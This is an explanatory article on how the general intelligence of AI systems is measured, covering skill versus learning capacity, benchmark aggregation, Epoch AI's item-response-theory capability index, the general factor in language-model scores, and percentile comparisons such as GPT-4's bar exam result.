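# Measuring the general intelligence of AI systems: what they can do and how well they learn

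## Skill, ability and the capacity to learn

Researchers who measure machine intelligence try to express in numbers how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, so that people can compare it with other systems, its own earlier versions and humans. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they give to many systems. Most disagreements in the field are about what the score means. Some measures score what a system can already do, such as answer exam questions or repair software. Others score how well it handles tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for, and how quickly it improves at them. Psychologists faced a similar choice when they began testing people in the early twentieth century, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from them.

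### What a chess result implies

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose that a person and a program like Deep Blue have equal chess ratings because they win equally often against the same opponents. They are equally good at chess, but the person's rating is much better evidence of other abilities. The person must have learned chess using capacities that also serve for other subjects, so the rating gives some reason to expect that they could learn other difficult things. This inference is only probable, because chess skill also depends heavily on practice. The program's rating gives no such reason, because its engineers supplied the search procedure and much of the chess knowledge, and it can do nothing outside chess.

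Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, drew a general rule from cases like this. If intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills, then skill at a single task never demonstrates it, unless the task itself consists in acquiring skills across a broad range. It was easy to mistake skill at chess for intelligence, because people use planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning to play it, as Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, noted in 1973. A machine can play without them, and Chollet adds that the builders of chess programs learned little about human thought from their success. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how the field tests its systems, even credits Kasparov's defeat to the research team, with the help of a powerful computer.

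The chess rating measures skill, which is how well a system performs a particular task at a given moment. An ability is an inferred capacity that explains performance across many tasks, such as inductive reasoning, which is finding the rule behind a set of examples. Hernández-Orallo describes tasks as instruments and abilities as the constructs they measure. An ability is necessary for the tasks it explains but may not be sufficient. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability along with other things. Learning capacity is how well a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Observers see a human chess player's skill and infer the player's abilities and learning capacity from what they know about people in general.

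The inference can fail even with tests that psychologists designed to measure ability. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that answered common types of IQ question. On the twelve tests whose results Hernández-Orallo reprints, it scored between 59 and 112.5 and averaged 96, close to the human average of about 100. Sanghi and Dowe had seen the types of question beforehand and written a routine for each, and they said the program was not intelligent. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that IQ tests assume the candidate is not simply a collection of algorithms written for IQ questions. That assumption is safe to make about people but may be false for a computer. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* likewise argues that human tests cannot be used directly to measure AI's abilities, though parts of them are worth adapting.

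### What definitions of intelligence ask for

Definitions of intelligence differ on whether it consists of achievement, learning or both. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 of them from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Several emphasize achievement, such as "the ability to solve hard problems", from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and "doing well at a broad range of tasks", from Hassan Masum. Others emphasize learning. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", H. Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Roger Schank said that it "means getting better over time". In 1921, V. A. C. Henmon included both in his definition, "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". The chess computer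 Deep Blue arguably meets Minsky's definition, but it does not meet Schank's, because the finished machine got better only when its engineers improved it.

Legg and Hutter found that definitions of intelligence commonly describe it as a property of an agent (anything that perceives and acts) interacting with an environment. The definitions also commonly relate intelligence to the agent's success at some goal and to how well it adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features in their own definition, which says that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

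That sentence contains both ideas. Chollet reads "achieve goals" as the part about skill and "in a wide range of environments" as the part about generality and adaptation. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) require the range to include situations that could not have been anticipated, so the agent has to learn quickly to do well. This excludes an agent with a ready-made routine for every environment on a known list, which the sentence would allow if taken literally. Learning is therefore a means to success and is not credited separately. The same is true of the formula Legg and Hutter built on the sentence, which averages expected reward over all computable environments.

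The sentence also reflects less agreement than one might expect from a summary of 70 definitions. The collection includes Legg and Hutter's own definition, and some entries fit the summary badly, such as L. L. Thurstone's, which is based on the capacity to inhibit an instinctive reaction. The survey does show that achievement and learning both recur, often in different people's definitions.

Legg and Hutter distinguish skill from the capacity to learn by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns fast but makes mistakes that an adult knows how to avoid. Legg and Hutter attribute disagreement about the answer to the time scale over which intelligence is judged. A test that demands an immediate answer mostly rewards experience, while one that allows unlimited time rewards very little, since an agent could blindly try a vast number of solutions until one worked.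 On their account, an agent shows intelligence by learning quickly within the constraints of the problem.

More recently, Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, defined artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. They concluded that, by this standard, the evidence at the time supported "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence.

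### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists have long made a similar distinction. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, a general and flexible capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and abilities that a person has acquired over time. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but usually has less crystallised intelligence because of having less experience. Legg and Hutter concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, because it is difficult to determine how much each influences the other. Chollet considers crystallised abilities such as reading and writing close to skills, calling them "multi-purpose skills", and wants tests of general AI to exclude them.

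Most standard intelligence tests are static: they test what people know and whether they can solve one-off problems. Good learners have often accumulated knowledge, so a static test indirectly measures some of their capacity to learn, but it underestimates good learners who had little schooling. Legg and Hutter describe an alternative, the dynamic test, in which the tester acts as a kind of teacher. The tester sets a problem, the candidate attempts it, the tester gives feedback, and the candidate must use that feedback on the next problem. Such tests are costly to run with people, and the tester's bias can affect the results, which is partly why they never became well established. When the candidate is a machine, software can act as the tester.

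### Testing tasks and testing abilities

AI research inherited the division in its definitions of AI. Minsky in 1968 called AI the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Hernández-Orallo contrasts this with a view, in the spirit of the computer scientist John McCarthy, that machines should "do tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Each view calls for its own kind of test. *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), the journal version of the survey, calls the first kind task-oriented evaluation and the second ability-oriented evaluation.

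Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a specified job. Judges may compare its behaviour with a human's, as in the Turing test, or the system may play against rivals or take a benchmark. The evaluator has a set of tasks *M* and a rule *R* that gives system *π* a score *R*(*π*, *μ*) on each task *μ* in *M*. This is the right approach for a medical device or a chess engine, because the user only wants it to do that job.

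Ability-oriented evaluation describes a system by what it is capable of doing. The evaluator must define the ability and then find exercises that require it, and both steps are open to challenge. Hernández-Orallo objects to treating automated planning competitions as tests of an ability, because the entrants cannot tell when an unfamiliar problem calls for planning. They plan because they were designed to, and never use planning for another purpose. The General Game Playing competition came closer to testing an ability, since entrants received the rules of a game only when play began. Even so, many good entrants of that period would have failed at Atari video games, as would systems that played Atari well if they had entered the competition.

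Adding more tasks to a test of skill does not by itself make it a test of ability. When developers know the tasks in advance, they can prepare for each one, and a score over fifty such tasks then measures fifty skills. Chollet made this criticism of the multi-task benchmarks of the late 2010s.

Hernández-Orallo assigned task-oriented evaluation to specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation to general ones. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, object that real systems do not divide so neatly. Many specialised machines work in changing surroundings among other agents, so even success at their one job requires more general abilities, and an overseer can learn little from a list of isolated successes about what will happen when conditions change. Meertens and colleagues also define ability more strictly, as success at relevant tasks that is reliable across varied conditions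 and not coincidental. The second requirement excludes a system that has memorised the answers.

Abilities are hard to assign to just one of the two families of measures. The first family scores present performance and the abilities that evaluators infer from it, and the second scores generalisation and learning. An ability estimate summarises a system's present performance when it is drawn from tasks the system was prepared for. It becomes evidence of generalisation once it predicts success on tasks that nobody prepared the system for.

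### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet defines generalisation informally as the ability to handle situations that differ from those previously encountered. System-centric generalisation is success in situations that the system itself has not met. Machine learning researchers usually test for this, for example by training an image classifier on one set of pictures and measuring its errors on others. The test ignores whatever knowledge the engineer built in. Developer-aware generalisation in effect treats the developer as part of the system, and requires success in situations that neither had met before. It applies even to a program that learns nothing. If an engineer studies a sample of pictures and writes fixed rules for sorting them, a fair test uses pictures outside that sample.

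Douglas Detterman, then editor of the journal *Intelligence*, made a similar distinction when he challenged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, to take a battery of intelligence tests. The programmers could see the types of test in advance at the first level of the challenge but not at the second, and he would consider a machine truly intelligent only if it passed the second level.

Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalisation, according to how far new situations may differ from old ones. The lowest is the absence of generalisation, where the system faces no uncertainty. For example, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible continuation never meets a position that its method does not already cover. The next is local generalisation, or robustness, which means handling new cases of a known kind after dense exposure to that kind. An image classifier has it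 if, after seeing many labelled pictures of cats and dogs, it can sort new ones of the same size and format.

Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a domestic robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks, across a wide range of domains, that share only abstract features with anything met before. His example is humans, and he notes that their generalisation is also developer-aware, since people today handle situations that none of their ancestors faced. In 2019, before most of today's large language models existed, he judged that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

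A system can be highly skilled and still rank low on this scale. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play when it beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data, and the final score does not show how much of either they used. A developer-aware test needs some record of both, which is easy to keep for a tic-tac-toe program and hard for a model trained on much of the public web.

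Developers can also train a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. This is called meta-learning. For instance, a system that has practised on thousands of small classification problems may need only a few labelled examples to master a new one.

### Position in a group and performance against a standard

Every test result has to be put on a scale. A driving test gives a criterion-referenced score, which measures what a person can do regardless of how others perform. The examiner checks a list of manoeuvres, and every candidate who carries them out safely passes. An IQ is a norm-referenced score, which gives a position within a comparison class, the set of people, systems or programs against which the test ranks the test-taker.

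The first IQs compared children with an age norm. The tester divided the mental age that a child's performance indicated by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests compare the raw score with the distribution of scores in a reference population and rescale it, commonly to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

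IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a woman answers 60 questions correctly on a test where adults average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Her IQ is 115, higher than about 84 per cent of adults. If she were compared with a group that averages 55 with the same standard deviation, her IQ would be 107.5, although nothing about her had changed.

Legg and Hutter reject IQ-style scores and prefer an absolute measure, because the reference population is fairly stable for people but not for machines. Some machines, they argue, may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and each advance in technology shifts the distribution. But someone has to choose the criterion for a criterion-referenced score, and readers can learn little from a score of 90 per cent on a benchmark unless they know how hard the questions were.

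Measures of skill and measures of learning capacity can each be norm-referenced or criterion-referenced. A chess rating is a norm-referenced measure of skill, since it depends on the pool of opponents. The number of practice rounds a system needs before it can win an unfamiliar game is a criterion-referenced measure of learning capacity, but it becomes norm-referenced when it is compared with other results, for example by reporting that nine in ten people need more rounds.

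## Combining benchmark scores into one number

Developers usually publish a new language model's scores on a dozen or more benchmarks, while readers mostly want one figure that ranks it against its rivals. The simplest such figure is the plain average. Here are the scores of two invented models, in per cent:

| | Mathematics | Coding | General knowledge | Plain average | Average with coding counted double |
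|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 67.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 72 | 69 | 70.5 |

Model A leads on the plain average, but model B leads if coding counts double. The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the weights. If the evaluator drops mathematics, B leads by 73.5 to 60. Adding a second mathematics benchmark instead, on which A scores 88 and B scores 62, puts A ahead by 74.5 to 67.25. Equal weights are therefore no more neutral than others, because the result still depends on which benchmarks the evaluator chose. Benchmarks on which scores vary widely also affect the ranking more than their nominal weights suggest. If models range from 20 to 80 per cent on one test and from 88 to 92 on another, the ranking depends almost entirely on the first.

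The company Artificial Analysis publishes a well-known weighted average of this kind, the Intelligence Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 was ahead only at its maximum setting for how much computation it could spend on each answer, and that one setting lower the leading models tied at 62.

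An average also requires scores for every model on the same benchmarks, and these rarely exist for models released several years apart. Evaluators stop running old benchmarks once new models get nearly everything right, and few people test old models on new benchmarks.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Psychologists have a method for comparing people who answered different questions. Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions, or items, together from patterns of success. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a version of it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

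expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score is the logistic function of the slope times the capability minus the difficulty. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model has a capability of 150 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, the product is 0.2 × (150 − 145) = 1. The logistic of 1 is 0.73, so the expected score is 73 per cent. If the difficulty were 160, the product would be −2 and the expected score would be 12 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent.

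The slope reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they vary a lot, scores rise slowly with capability. With a slope of 0.05, the same model would score 56 per cent on the easier benchmark and 38 per cent on the harder one.

Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues used least squares to find the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the published ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table.

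The method can work with so many gaps because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark. A later model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on a hard one. The newest model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73 per cent. If both slopes are 0.2, the later model is 10 points above the old one, the hard benchmark is 5 points above the later model, and the newest model is 5 points above the hard benchmark. The newest model is therefore 20 points above the old one, although they never took the same benchmark. The real fit must also estimate the slopes, and it combines many such links.

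The comparison becomes unreliable when there are few links, so Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the reference page *Epoch AI* on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the two datasets.

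A single number per model predicts its individual benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81, where 1 is perfect prediction. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repair tasks, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate values for some fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In software engineering, Astra was at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167.

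The fitted scale does not remove the weighting problem. In ordinary item response theory, if the model fits the data exactly, a person's estimated ability should not depend on which questions they answered, apart from sampling error. The manual for Stata, a statistics package, calls this property invariance. Ho and colleagues concede that their version lacks some properties of this kind because it uses benchmark averages. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

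They also tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by refitting the model 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time. The estimated rate of progress at the frontier stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units per year in 95 per cent of the refits. This supports the estimated trend, but it is little help in judging which of two closely matched AI models is better.

### What a point on the scale means

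The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving the slopes. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. For its public index, the ECI, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable, and ECI scores are unrelated to IQ scores.

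*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 as of 11 November 2026. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Small gaps between models may be noise, since Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, runs from 145.3 to 148.5. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a revised method that gives better-justified estimates of this uncertainty.

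Ten points may not mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Within the formula, equal steps have equal effects on the odds of success. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, for example, every 5 points multiply the odds by about 2.7. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, says that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals in the way that a temperature scale does.

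One of Ho and colleagues' own checks supports Lewis. They replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted the scores about equally well. The two curves can space the same models differently, and the data do not show which spacing is right, so the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. Other scales space the models differently again. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Steady progress on the index therefore corresponded to exponential growth in time horizons.

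### Saturated benchmarks and faulty questions

The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a benchmark separates models well only if their capabilities are near its difficulty. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model's expected score goes from 50 to 88 per cent as its capability rises from 145 to 155, but only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent as it rises from 165 to 175. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models have all reached the flat part at the top. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years.

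Designers can delay a benchmark's saturation by varying the difficulty of its questions widely, but this makes the results noisier. *A benchmark is a sensor* considers a designer with 1,000 questions to write. If the questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark detects small differences between models near that level and very little elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers more models, but only a few questions help measure any one level. A new benchmark can also be too hard to give much information. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores on them are close to zero.

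Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong for 10 per cent of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly gets 90 per cent, and with a slope of 0.2 the formula places it 11 points above the benchmark's difficulty. A much stronger model gets the same score and placing. A score well above 90 per cent would be suspicious, since a model could get it only by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

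FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, had faulty questions and later became saturated. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected edition with 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

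The 5 per cent and 97.6 per cent scores come from different sets of problems, but most of the rise reflects a large improvement in the models, not the corrections to the problems. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and every fault had caused graders to reject a correct answer, a perfect model would still have scored 58 per cent. Tier 4 is now of little use for ranking the best models, because they solve almost every problem and each problem is worth 2.3 percentage points.

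### The general factor

An index that gives each model a single capability score makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they do. Epoch AI measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree when ranking the same models, using a correlation where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

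The psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked different. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for these positive correlations in a population.

Researchers look for such dimensions with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many tests by a few unobserved factors. A closely related technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If every pair among *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

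(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

The first principal component explains 55 per cent of the variance in scores on ten tests if every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, and 82 per cent if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. It explains 25 per cent of the variance in scores on four tests even if the tests are uncorrelated. Researchers therefore often run a parallel analysis, which compares the components with those found in random data of the same size and keeps only those that explain more variance than the matching random ones.

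The first studies of language models disagreed about how many dimensions underlie their benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed that a handful of components explain much of the variation in benchmark scores. Within some model families, scores on these components rose with the logarithm of training compute.

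Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models from the public repository Hugging Face. They used 12 tests, mostly assembled from existing benchmarks of school and professional knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. All the correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. In people, the mean correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

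Ilić and Gignac offered some explanations for the difference. Many of their tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, so chance affected the scores less than it does in human testing. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, and none measured spatial ability. When they looked only at the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

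They had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge, but that model gave impossible values. A model with a single factor did not fit well either. The model they accepted has a general factor, one narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined, and three extra correlations between particular tests.

More recent analyses also find one dominant dimension, but its size varies:

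- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, used the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half the variance.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models and 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributed almost 70 per cent to one factor, though up to three components were larger than chance would produce.
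- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component held 90 per cent among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks.

These percentages depend on the number and variety of the tests, which models the researchers included and how they handled missing scores, so they don't measure how general AI is. Burnham, for example, had to estimate many missing scores from similar cases.

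Burnham also examined the second component, which was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long series of actions, and negative weights to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest were all Claude models, so he called the component "Claudiness". This pattern matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

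### From correlated scores to general intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai proposed using the term "artificial general intelligence" for the positive manifold, whereas most people use it for a level of ability comparable to a human's. Ilić and Gignac preferred the more cautious "artificial general ability". Used this way, both terms describe a property of a group of systems, because correlations between test scores can't be calculated from a single model. A group of very weak models could have a strong *g* if some were slightly better than others at everything.

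Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would cause the regularity. The regularity does not prove that the capacity exists. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores would also correlate if each test drew on a sample of many small mental processes and the samples overlapped.

For language models, the scale of training is an obvious common cause. Newer models have generally had more data and computation, which could raise all their scores together. Krakauer tested part of this explanation by removing from each score what the model's release date predicted. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so it does not only reflect newer models being better. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during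 training), which accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation. But release date and parameter count are both imperfect measures of the scale of training, so scale could explain more than either of them does.

Even if scale fully explained *g*, *g* would not be an illusion. If more training on ordinary text improves a model at law, algebra and programming at once, the improvement is general in an important sense. Burnham describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on those tasks together. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and all of them rise because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one.

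Burnham takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although training on such data could carry over to other tasks. He suggests testing models on something unusual that is absent from their training data, to see whether the results correlate with the general dimension, but outsiders cannot tell what would be unusual because they do not know what the training data contained.

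Another objection is that many of the models are slightly adjusted versions of existing ones, and a hundred variants of one model are not a hundred independent observations. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed 85 per cent of them, partly by comparing names and parameter counts. They got very similar results with looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models. This shows that near-copies did not create the result, but models with different names can still derive from the same base model. Half of the models whose size they knew had 7.24 billion parameters or fewer, and only a few organisations had released widely used base models of about that size. Most large models were also trained on overlapping collections of internet text, so removing duplicates could never make them fully independent.

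The tests may measure achievement more than ability. Two of the three tests that Ilić and Gignac classed as fluid reasoning were mathematics tests, and they accept that none of the three was a pure measure of fluid reasoning. They also leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or "artificial general achievement". They note that developers know not to train models on the benchmarks used to evaluate them, but this is weak evidence that the tests measure ability, because it describes what developers should do rather than what they actually do.

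Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks for which leading developers had published results with estimates from benchmarks for which they had not. If developers tuned their models to the first group, its estimates should be higher. They were higher, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large as the 0.12 units observed, and progress was about 0.55 units a year. This suggests that tuning to particular benchmarks does not explain most of the common dimension, but broad training on the kinds of task that all benchmarks contain still might.

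Finally, the size of *g* depends on which models are tested. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 per cent on a mathematics test and 30 and 20 on a writing test, while two models from 2026 score 80 and 90 on mathematics and 90 and 80 on writing. Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, however, the correlation is 0.95, and the first component holds 97 per cent of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives a similar warning about its own figures, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

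Krakauer's results for separate periods fit this account. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from April to September 2024, and 64 per cent among four released after that. When he pooled all the periods, the share stayed above 90 per cent. He interprets the decline as growing specialisation, with some models becoming better at long reasoning and others at recall. But the last two groups are very small, and he says the data cannot confirm a second factor.

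Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and have equal variance have a mean correlation of exactly −0.25, whatever the models are like. The positive correlations are more informative: 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming.

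Human *g* has much firmer support on this point. Researchers have found it in many populations, and Krakauer cites work in which general factors from independently constructed test batteries correlated above 0.95. To match that for AI, researchers would need to test many unrelated models from the same period on several sets of tests that differ more from each other than current benchmarks do.

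## Percentiles against humans

A capability index puts models on a common scale, but nothing on that scale corresponds to a person. Researchers who want to compare a model with people usually give both the same test and report the model's percentile, which is the percentage of people in the comparison class who scored lower.

The modern IQ, or deviation IQ, expresses the same position on a different scale. It is 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is how many standard deviations a score is above the sample's mean (negative if the score is below it).

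If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, each IQ has a matching percentile:

| IQ | 70 | 85 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Percentile | 2.3 | 16 | 50 | 84 | 97.7 | 99.9 |

Percentiles and IQs show how a person compares with other people, not how much intelligence the person has. If better schools added ten correct answers to everybody's score and the tester then updated the norms, every percentile and IQ would stay the same. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because no point on the scale stands for zero intelligence. Equal differences in IQ also correspond to unequal differences in percentile. A person who goes from an IQ of 100 to 115 overtakes 34 per cent of the population, while one who goes from 130 to 145 overtakes about 2 per cent.

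The position also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose an AI system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on a medical test that three groups of people have taken:

| Comparison class | Mean | Standard deviation | *z* | IQ formula gives | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40 | 15 | 1.33 | 120 | 91 |
| University graduates | 55 | 10 | 0.5 | 107.5 | 69 |
| Doctors | 75 | 10 | −1.5 | 77.5 | 7 |

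The system does better than 90 per cent of adults but worse than 93 per cent of doctors, so the developer could truthfully report the first figure and a critic the second.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Something similar happened with the bar exam, which American law graduates generally have to pass before they can practise. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test-takers. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share and which is half multiple choice and half written. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, but the figure matched a table from the Illinois exam of February 2019. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* identifies that table as the benchmark the original researchers cited.

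Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the choice of February. Most people who sit the exam in that month have already failed it in July, and repeat takers tend to score lower, as he explains in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. In 2024 he published a re-evaluation that placed the same GPT-4 score, 298 points, in several groups:

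| Comparison class | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Takers who passed | 45 to 48 | 69 | 15 |

Martínez had to estimate the last two rows, because nobody publishes the full distribution for those groups. He assumed that first-time takers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 143.8 on each half. GPT-4's 158 on the multiple-choice half is 14.2 points above that mean, and its 140 on the written half is 3.8 points below. With a standard deviation of roughly 18 points, those differences correspond to the 79th and 42nd percentiles. To get the last row, he removed everyone below the usual pass mark of 270. He reports GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of this group in his summary and at the 45th in his detailed results. The 45th is closer to what his method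 yields.

He also checked the score itself by rerunning the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 got 75.6 per cent right, against 75.7 per cent originally. But the score depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent right when simply told to answer the question, and 79.5 per cent with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. Those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time takers.

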